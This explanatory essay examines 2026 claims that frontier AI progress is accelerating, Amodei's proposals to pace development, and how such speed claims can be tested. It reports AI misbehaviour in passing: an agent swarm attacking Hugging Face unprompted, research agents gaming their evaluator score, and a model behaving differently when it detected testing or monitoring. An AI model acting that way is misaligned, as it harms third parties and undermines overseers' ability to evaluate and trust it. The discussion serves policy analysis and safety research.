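# When an AI developer says progress is faster than expected: whether that justifies slowing down, and how the claim can be checked

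## The 2026 claims that AI is advancing faster, and the terms needed to judge them

During 2026, senior people at the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies began to argue publicly that their industry might have to slow down. One reason they gave was that AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, were improving quickly, and the companies had started using them to help build the next ones. Only a few developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general models. The industry calls the best models at any given time "the frontier".

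The debate centres on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September 2026. Amodei wants developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though he says progress would still seem fast. He thought earlier calls for a slowdown, which go back to 2023, made little sense at the time, but two developments in the last few months convinced him that a slowdown makes sense now.

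### What Amodei claimed and proposed

He begins by saying that AI "has been advancing drastically faster" since "roughly this summer", mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He fears that this process, left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems it produces.

His other concern is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally prone to pursue aims its makers did not intend, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He bases that estimate on "the accelerating rate of AI capability development", so it depends on the claim about speed. The July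 attack is evidence of how agents can behave, regardless of how fast the field is moving.

The sentence about speed claims that progress sped up, that the change came around the summer of 2026, and that AI's own contribution to research was the main cause. Any of these could be wrong while the others were right. Developers might have sped up because they bought more chips. Or AI might do a large share of the research without speeding up overall progress, because the remaining problems have become harder. Amodei gives no figure for "drastically" in this passage. He supports the claim with links to an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist and a page of Anthropic's, so the only evidence so far is the developers' own accounts.

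His remedy has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every developer would give a team of outside assessors continuing access to its systems and staff, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
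2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Competition law makes such agreements between rivals risky, and according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei wants the US government to issue an antitrust waiver so that the companies can talk at all.
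3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a range of possible deals, from a ban on AI help with biological weapons to a mutual "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Amodei thinks a full worldwide pause unlikely, because verifying it would be extremely hard.

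Infobae also points out that the only step Anthropic takes alone is letting others watch, and that any actual slowing depends on others agreeing to it. That was a fair description of the September plan. The watching, at least, has started. In November, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's rate of progress from inside the company.

### Level claims, rate claims and surprise claims

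Statements about rapid progress sound alike and need quite different evidence.

A level claim is a claim that models can now do some particular thing. For example, Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. Someone with access to those companies could check this without knowing anything about the previous year.

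A rate claim, such as Amodei's in September, is that progress is faster than it used to be. Checking it takes at least three measurements, because one gives only a level and two give only a speed. In the same sentence of the June essay, Amodei adds that models got this far in only four years, having started out barely able to write a coherent line of code. That describes an average speed over four years, which would be the same if progress had been steady or had slowed down halfway.

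A surprise claim is a claim that progress is faster or slower than someone forecast. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made one in July when he said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Checking such a claim requires the original forecast, preferably one the forecaster wrote down before the events.

Rate and surprise claims can seem to conflict and both be true. Suppose a company expects the speed of progress to double over a year, but it rises by only 50%. Its chief executive could truthfully say that AI is advancing faster than before but more slowly than expected. Zuckerberg's remark therefore does not refute Amodei's claim.

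In the passage about speed, Amodei compares the months since the summer with the time before, and he mentions no forecast. He may sound surprised when he describes becoming convinced, but people also change course when something they predicted happens. Whether AI has advanced faster than expected is a separate question, and the answer depends on whose expectations are used.

A single sentence can also mix the kinds of claim. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his November sequel setting out principles for a law, that "everything is happening faster, and AI is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". The second claim doesn't support the first, because models that improve at a constant speed will also pass human performance in one field after another.

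### Units of progress

Measuring how fast AI is advancing requires a unit of progress, and AI research has no natural one. The simplest measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as several hundred mathematics problems scored by the percentage solved. Benchmarks measure how capable a model is reasonably well, but they are a poor measure of how fast models are improving. A rise from 40 to 50 per cent may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 85 to 95, and once a model solves every problem, later models cannot score higher, however much better they are.

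A capability index is meant to avoid this problem by combining results from many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one score per model, so that the scale still measures progress after models have reached the top of the easier tests. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. An index can be used to calculate an acceleration factor, which is the current rate of progress divided by an earlier one. If the best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 15, the factor is 1.5. Some of the 5 extra points may come from more computing power, staff or data. The part that comes from using AI in research is the AI-attributable acceleration, and Amodei's wording implies that it makes up most of the total acceleration.

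Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. A programmer who finishes twice as much code in a day with AI has an uplift of two. But a company whose programmers have an uplift of two will not improve its models twice as fast if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips to become free.

A time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, often 50 per cent. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be a few minutes.

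Whether growth in time horizons counts as "faster" progress depends on the scale. If the horizon grows from one hour to two in six months, and from two hours to four in the next six, it gains hours twice as fast in the second period, but its doubling time, the usual measure for this kind of growth, stays at six months. On that scale, progress accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter. Someone who calls progress "drastically faster" without naming a scale could mean either.

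### Self-improvement, pacing and pausing

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help more. It comes in degrees, and the "full" form needs no human work. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet" (reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Three months later Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The statements are compatible if he meant the partial form, as he seems to have done, since he described it as AI's "growing ability" to build the next generation.

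Others use the term only for the full form. In The Star's *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI* (2026), it means models improving themselves without human intervention, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects before long. So the head of one company can say that recursive self-improvement has begun while a scientist at another expects it soon, and both may be describing the same situation.

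Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which models become more capable, while development continues. A pause is a temporary stop to some or all training, testing or release. According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

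It is unclear how much slowing the word implies. In September, Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could do good. In the November essay, he offers a specific measure: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on making future models more capable. He presents this as an experiment and a small first step. Häggström (2026) quotes the offer with dismay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had already compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. Even for readers who don't share his view that only stopping will do, two weeks per model is far short of a year or two.

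### Other statements from the industry

Amodei's title echoes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of AI developers published on 28 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 by the next day. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, so a person could sign without believing that progress had sped up.

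OpenAI's response to the letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, is also about the future. The company believes that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said something similar on a podcast after the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities.

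Pachocki went further in his 6 September essay, "An Alien Mind" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, 2026). He believes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). His argument is about the gap between capabilities and safety work, so it could hold even if progress were fast but not accelerating. That same weekend, OpenAI also described how it uses AI to accelerate its own research (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). Of all these statements, that account comes closest to supporting Amodei on the cause of the acceleration, though it too is a developer's description of its own work.

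After Amodei's essay was published, Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and said that OpenAI, too, would accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither reply endorses the whole plan. Altman's and Musk's agreement about slowing down is also not evidence that AI sped up in the summer.

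The first question about the September claim is whether, if true, it would be a reason to slow down. Speed does no harm by itself, but Amodei argues that risk prevention needs time to keep up. By that argument, the pace of safety work matters as much as the pace of capabilities.

People outside the companies have little way to check whether the claim is true. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". A speed limit on self-improvement would be hard to verify for the same reason. Amodei's model for such a limit is SALT, the American and Soviet agreements of the 1970s on nuclear missiles. Missiles can be counted using satellite images, but according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks exactly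 the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Developers publish long reports on their models, and Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

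## How faster progress could justify slowing down

With the unstated steps filled in, Amodei's argument that risk prevention needs time to keep up looks like this:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than they used to.
2. Safety work takes calendar time and has not sped up as much.
3. Models will therefore become dangerous before the safeguards are ready.
4. Slowing down would buy time, and developers would use that time well.
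5. The extra safety would be worth more than the delay costs.

The safeguards include the training that makes a model behave as intended, the tests that check whether it does, and defences outside the company, such as patched software and new laws.

The claim that AI has sped up since the summer is relevant only to step 1. Even if capabilities are accelerating and safety work is not, safeguards might still be ready in time, because they might be so far ahead that capabilities could gain on them for years without catching up. Safeguards could also be late without any acceleration, as Pachocki's argument implies.

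Amodei attributes the acceleration to AI systems becoming good enough at research to speed up progress in capabilities, but such systems might speed up safety research by just as much. Anyone who accepts his explanation needs a reason to think that safety research benefits less.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, made a more cautious argument in a guest post on Noahpinion. It read the employees' open letter as claiming that developers are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. None of these claims requires progress to have already accelerated. The institute also drew a weaker conclusion, that the US government should prepare for pacing now, using measures that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be overblown.

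### How much time faster progress removes

Suppose AI models will become dangerous in some particular way, such as being able to run a large cyberattack unaided, once they score D points above today's best model on a capability index. If the best score rises by g points a year, there are D/g years left to prepare.

Suppose D is 15 points and the safeguards against this danger will take nine months to finish. At 15 points a year, developers have 12 months, so the safeguards would be ready three months early. If growth rises to 28.5 points a year, developers have 6.3 months, and the safeguards would be 2.7 months late. To give the safety team its nine months, growth would have to fall by about 30 per cent to 20 points a year, which is still a third faster than before the acceleration.

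The other way to close the gap is to finish the safeguards sooner. If AI makes safety work s times as fast, the safeguards take 9/s months, and growth can be as high as 20 × s points a year with the safeguards still ready in time. If s is above about 1.4, the developer doesn't need to slow down. A developer could also combine slower growth with faster safety work, for example by moving researchers and chips from capabilities to safety.

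| Growth (points a year) | Speed-up of safety work | Months until the dangerous level | Months until safeguards are ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | none | 12 | 9 | 3 months to spare |
| 28.5 | none | 6.3 | 9 | 2.7 months late |
| 20 | none | 9 | 9 | just in time |
| 24 | 1.2 times | 7.5 | 7.5 | just in time |
| 28.5 | 1.43 times | 6.3 | 6.3 | just in time |

The result depends heavily on D. If the dangerous level is only 10 points away, developers would reach it in eight months even at the old speed, before the nine-month safety programme is finished. If it is 25 points away, they would reach it in ten and a half months at the new speed, after the safeguards are ready, so this danger would give them no reason to slow down. Nobody can tell which distance is right just from knowing that progress has sped up. Amodei comes closest to an estimate when he worries that a swarm of agents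 could take over the internet within six to twelve months. A nine-month programme would finish three months too late if the danger arrived at the start of that range, and three months early if it arrived at the end.

D also differs from one danger to another, as does the time that safeguards take. According to the Institute for Progress paper, developers can give defenders early access to a model that is good at hacking, so that they can find and patch flaws before attackers can use it. A US government programme, for example, gives 30 days of early access. The paper argues that patching in advance is much harder for engineered viruses. The same growth rate could therefore be slow enough for cybersecurity and far too fast for biology.

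The calculation also assumes that growth stays constant. If AI keeps getting better at improving AI, growth will keep rising and developers will have less than 6.3 months.

### Whether AI speeds up safety work too

Some safety tasks have probably already passed a speed-up of 1.4. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic and its fellows programme in which AI agents did safety research largely on their own. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten known faults in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules).

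For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, get a score from a separate evaluator and try again. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large.

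To compare the agents with people, the team then paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing a method, and got 30 proposals covering seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck.

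A smaller test more closely resembled a developer's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to fix the same ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

So AI can do some safety tasks much more than 1.4 times as fast as people can. Whether it makes safety work as a whole 1.4 times as fast depends on what share of the work those tasks make up, which the experiment doesn't measure. In the example, the developer has to save 2.7 months out of nine. If AI does its share of the work ten times as fast as people, that share has to be about a third of the total. If only a quarter of the work can be automated, the safeguards will be about two weeks late even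 if AI does that quarter instantly.

Much of the work will probably be hard to speed up. The agents needed benchmarks to aim at, and no benchmark exists for an undiscovered fault. Some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so testing each fix would also take days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

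Checking the agents takes time too. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method and hoping for a luckier score. A benchmark shows whether a fix works on these tasks, but on others only human judgement can. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns that people may miss an automated researcher's mistakes on those tasks. AI also does little to speed up the parts of the job that fall to governments, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow.

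Some evidence suggests that safeguards are already behind. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra, a new OpenAI model, detected about half the time that safety testers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Although this account is second-hand and concerns one model, it is better evidence that safeguards are late than any measurement of capability growth. Anthropic's assessment of its own models was milder. Its August report rated the risk of them going off the rails as "low", up from "very low", according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (The Indian Express).

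### What developers would do with the time

In 2023 an open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Amodei and Altman did not, according to The Indian Express. Amodei now explains that nobody had a good plan for the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so he thinks studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he would spend the time on alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), security and testing. He also wants the public to have more time to decide how society should use AI.

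This argument depends on the level that models have reached, and it would be just as good if they had taken ten years to get there. It is also a reason to save most of the slowdown for later, because if research on weak models teaches little, some of the nine months of safety work in the example cannot start yet. Suppose that four of those months require a model within five points of the dangerous level. At 28.5 points a year, the industry covers the last five points in about two months. To allow four months, growth would have to fall to 15 points a year over that stretch, however slowly developers had gone before. But nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and a developer that waits for the ideal moment to slow down may miss it.

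Not everyone agreed in 2023 that there was little to learn. In *We're not ready*, an essay from that October, Holden Karnofsky wrote that the best models could already teach people "a huge amount". He thought the right policy might be decades of pauses, perhaps with small steps forward in between. The August experiment gives him some support. Its agents developed their methods on small models, far weaker than today's best, and the methods carried over to larger ones. The experiment supports Amodei too, because the faults that most worry the researchers who ran it may appear only in models that can work for days.

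Other critics doubt that "an extra year or two" would be enough. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. He and Amodei could agree on how fast AI is advancing and still disagree on how long the slowdown must last. If the safeguards in the example take five years instead of nine months, growth has to fall by nearly 90 per cent, to 3 points a year, which is close to a pause.

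Lifland also estimates how long Amodei's proposals would delay AI progress. Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait longer than Anthropic's 14 days, perhaps 60 to 90, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. In Lifland's modelling, applying such a waiting period to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. Postponing a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

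All these figures are uncertain, and they come from someone who wants a much larger slowdown. But they show that holding up one part of development for six weeks can delay dangerous models by much less. In the worked example, the developer needs to gain 2.7 months. The legal waiting period would come fairly close to that, while the 14-day version would provide less than a fifth of it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, doubts that the companies know what to do with more time. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good choices can make the risks very small. He thinks Amodei is relying on careful execution and moderate caution. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he describes the plan in a post by the researcher Boaz Barak as improving today's alignment and monitoring methods bit by bit and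 hoping for the best. He says even that plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

Amodei now has a better answer to the question he asked in 2023, because researchers have models worth studying and a list of things to study. But he has not given a reason to think the work will take one or two years rather than ten.

### What the delay would cost

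Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, every year of delay could lead to a great many preventable deaths.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, offers one way to weigh the harm of delay against its benefit. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 per cent, die each year. Carlsmith assumes that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would prevent all of those deaths, which makes delay look as harmful as possible. Even on that assumption, a year's delay is worth it for people alive today if it lowers their chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

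The bar is even lower for the survival of humanity as a whole, because Carlsmith puts the risk of other catastrophes of that size, such as an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 per cent a year. He thinks safety research could easily clear both bars for several years, though perhaps not for decades. By the same method, the 2.7-month delay in the worked example would have to lower the risk to people alive today by about 0.17 percentage points.

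The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2026 and concluded that less delay was justified. As Carlsmith summarises it, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now and finds that a slowdown of more than a few years would usually not be worthwhile. In both calculations, how quickly the risk falls during the delay matters much more than how high it was to begin with. Even a 99 per cent risk of catastrophe would not justify a delay that did nothing to reduce it, so the case for slowing down depends on having a good use for the time.

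These calculations leave out a lot. Carlsmith assumes at first that everyone slows down together, but a developer that slows alone may hand the lead to its rivals. He also notes that the world could become more dangerous during the delay, for example if existing AI makes biological attacks easier. In favor of slowing down, the Institute for Progress paper argues that pacing need not slow innovation overall, because companies could move people and chips into spreading existing AI and defending against its misuse. Rodriguez similarly argues that people could keep using today's models during a slowdown, and that businesses have barely begun to exploit them.

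### The argument from surprise

Progress that is faster than forecast is a separate reason for caution. A failed forecast shows that the forecaster's method is flawed, so she should trust her other predictions less.

Suppose she expects models to reach a dangerous level in 12 months, while the safeguards will be ready in nine. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two months, she puts the chance of models reaching that level before the safeguards are ready at 7 per cent. Then progress in some related area turns out much faster than she predicted. She cannot tell what this means for when models will become dangerous, so she keeps her best guess at 12 months but widens the standard deviation to six. The chance that they become dangerous before the safeguards are ready rises to 31 per cent, solely because she is less certain about the timing.

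Economists have a theory of what to do when uncertainty is high and a decision is hard to reverse. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when doing so would destroy it for good. Waiting keeps both choices open, and people may meanwhile learn more about what the land is worth. Developing it now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Arrow and Fisher showed that this chance has value even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call it option value.

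The same reasoning applies to training a more capable model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe model brings benefits worth 10, a dangerous one causes a permanent loss of 100, and waiting six months reduces the total by 2 but reveals which kind the model is. If the chance of danger is 1 per cent, training now is worth 8.9 on average and waiting is worth 7.9, so the developer should go ahead. If the chance is 5 per cent, training now is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 7.5. Training now is still better than never training, which is worth 0, but waiting is better than both. A failed forecast that raises the developer's estimate of the danger from 1 to 5 per cent is therefore enough to change the decision from training now to waiting.

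If the developer learns nothing by waiting, it loses 2 and then faces the same gamble, so the case for waiting disappears. Developers can learn some of what they need to know, such as why current models misbehave, from models they already have. But they may have to build the next model to learn what it can do. Option value is therefore a better argument for smaller steps with more testing between them than for stopping altogether. Waiting, like training, can also have irreversible consequences, because people can die waiting for a cure.

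The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, supports a similar conclusion. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That is a good reply to anyone who wants proof of catastrophe before acting, but it is less help in choosing how much to slow down. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. The Rio version avoids this problem because it covers only cost-effective measures, but applying it requires estimating the costs.

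Unexpectedly fast progress makes the strongest case for measures that keep options open with little sacrifice. Carlsmith calls one of them "building the brakes", which means ensuring that developers and governments could slow AI down if stronger evidence showed they had to. A failed forecast can justify building that ability before it justifies slowing down.

### Objections to both arguments

Unexpectedly fast progress may have nothing to do with danger. If models get better at proving theorems much faster than anyone predicted, they may be no closer to helping someone build a weapon. But if a forecaster based her predictions for both skills on the growth of computing power, and one has failed badly, the other is in doubt too. A skill that is harmless in itself can also make AI better at AI research. These are mainly reasons for developers to test for dangerous skills sooner. If good tests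 find none, the surprise is a much weaker reason to slow down.

One could also reasonably object that speed and surprise don't matter, because the danger comes from what models can do. A model that can take over the internet is just as dangerous if everyone expected it. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails, regardless of what was forecast. Likewise, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when models above a given capability level are developed.

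As the objection says, a danger doesn't have to be surprising to justify action. But speed still matters, because safeguards take time to build and the work has to start before models reach the dangerous level. In the worked example, the safeguards take nine months, so work has to start when models are about 11 points below that level if growth is 15 points a year, and about 21 points below it if growth is 28.5 points a year. A developer that tests only for the dangerous level will start too late at either speed.

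The hardest objection is that if faster progress is a reason to slow down, slower progress would seem to be a reason to speed up. By that reasoning, when Zuckerberg said that agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected, perhaps Meta should have taken that as permission to go faster.

The objection is partly correct. If growth in the worked example fell to 10 points a year, developers would have 18 months, twice as long as the safeguards need, and a company that had been holding back for this reason should stop holding back. Carlsmith accepts the general point. He thinks decisions to pause and to resume should both depend on the benefits and drawbacks of further delay, and he criticises people who would demand near-proof of safety before lifting a restriction.

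A developer that finishes its safeguards three months early loses three months of benefits, which is less serious than the irreversible harm it might allow by finishing them three months late. It is therefore reasonable to want more evidence before speeding up than before slowing down.

Slower progress than expected also shows that the forecast was wrong, so it should make the forecaster less confident, just as faster progress does. Suppose that, after a slow year, the forecaster in the earlier example moves her best guess for the dangerous level from 12 months away to 18. If she also widens the standard deviation from two months to six, the chance that danger arrives within nine months is still 7 per cent. She has no reason to speed up, because the added uncertainty raises the risk by as much as the later date lowers it.

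## Faster than whose forecast

Testing a claim that progress is faster than expected requires a forecast written down beforehand, with a date, a measure that other people can apply, and a range in which the forecaster thinks the result will probably fall. Someone then has to obtain a result on the same measure.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made such a forecast in January 2026. She predicted that the longest 50 per cent time horizon METR had reported by 31 December would be 24 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours and the same chance that it would be above about 40 hours. At the end of the year, anyone can check her forecast against METR's published results.

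Many statements about surprising progress have no forecast behind them. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, for example, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) compared progress with the publishing schedule of the International AI Safety Report, which they produce. An annual report would fall behind even if progress matched every forecast, and the same article describes capabilities as advancing "quickly and steadily".

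Some forecasts have no date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic has defined that threshold, but the quoted wording gives no date or probability for meeting it.

A forecast is also hard to check when its measure is vague. Anthropic has publicly predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had to define the phrase himself before he could put the chance of this at about 6 per cent. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gives the company some credit for predicting anything, but wishes it had been more precise and had added predictions for the years in between.

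Even a carefully worded forecast can turn out to be ambiguous. Cotra predicted that in 2026 AI would probably not be able to write a paper from scratch for a top mathematics journal. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people told her that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write such a paper. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she counts the prediction as beaten in spirit because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

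If a forecast has no range, readers can't tell a surprising result from an ordinary miss. Cotra forecast that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 at the end of 2026, up from 154, but gave no range. If the score came out at 172, readers couldn't tell from her forecast whether that should surprise her. For the combined revenue of three AI companies, she gave a median of $110 billion and a range of $60 billion to $300 billion, so even $250 billion would be within what she thought likely.

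The result also has to be on the same scale as the forecast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. A jump in Anthropic's index could not settle whether Cotra's forecast of 169 was too low.

### How long a doubling takes to show

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster expects the best score on an index to rise by 15 points a year, but it starts rising by 30. Each reading of the index has a standard error of 2 points, so it falls within 2 points of the true score about two-thirds of the time. A rise is the difference between two readings and includes the errors of both, so its standard error is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points.

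| Months since the change | Forecast rise | Actual rise, on average | Extra points | Extra points in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 5.3 |

After three months, the extra 3.75 points could easily be noise, because errors in the readings would produce a lead that large about 9 per cent of the time even if growth had not changed. A forecaster who saw the index rise by 7.5 points in that time could say only that growth was probably between 8 and 52 points a year, or from half to three and a half times what she expected. After a year, chance is no longer a serious explanation for the lead.

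With errors of this size, one summer of data cannot establish a doubling, and Amodei had little more than that when he made his claim in September. A more precise index would have helped, because one summer of readings with half-point errors would be as informative as a whole year is in the example.

Even with precision, another source of noise would remain, because models arrive one at a time and some are unusually good. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored about eight points higher on the company's index than its best model of two months earlier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that a gain of that size took about six months on the old trend, and that the next model, Opus 4.7, was back on that trend.

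Claims that progress has sped up are hard to check partly because the earlier rate is also an estimate. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one benchmark in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, but it had only about a year of earlier results for that benchmark and warns that it could have missed a change.

### Forecasts for 2025

The largest set of recorded forecasts comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. It asked 421 people what would happen by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the actual outcomes.

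| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
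| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on capabilities, with predictions that were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. But they were not typical of the public. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so a result that matched their forecasts might have surprised almost anyone else.

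The date of each answer also matters. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent. A forecast of 40 per cent implied a twentyfold rise if it was made before the announcement, but less than a doubling if it was made afterwards.

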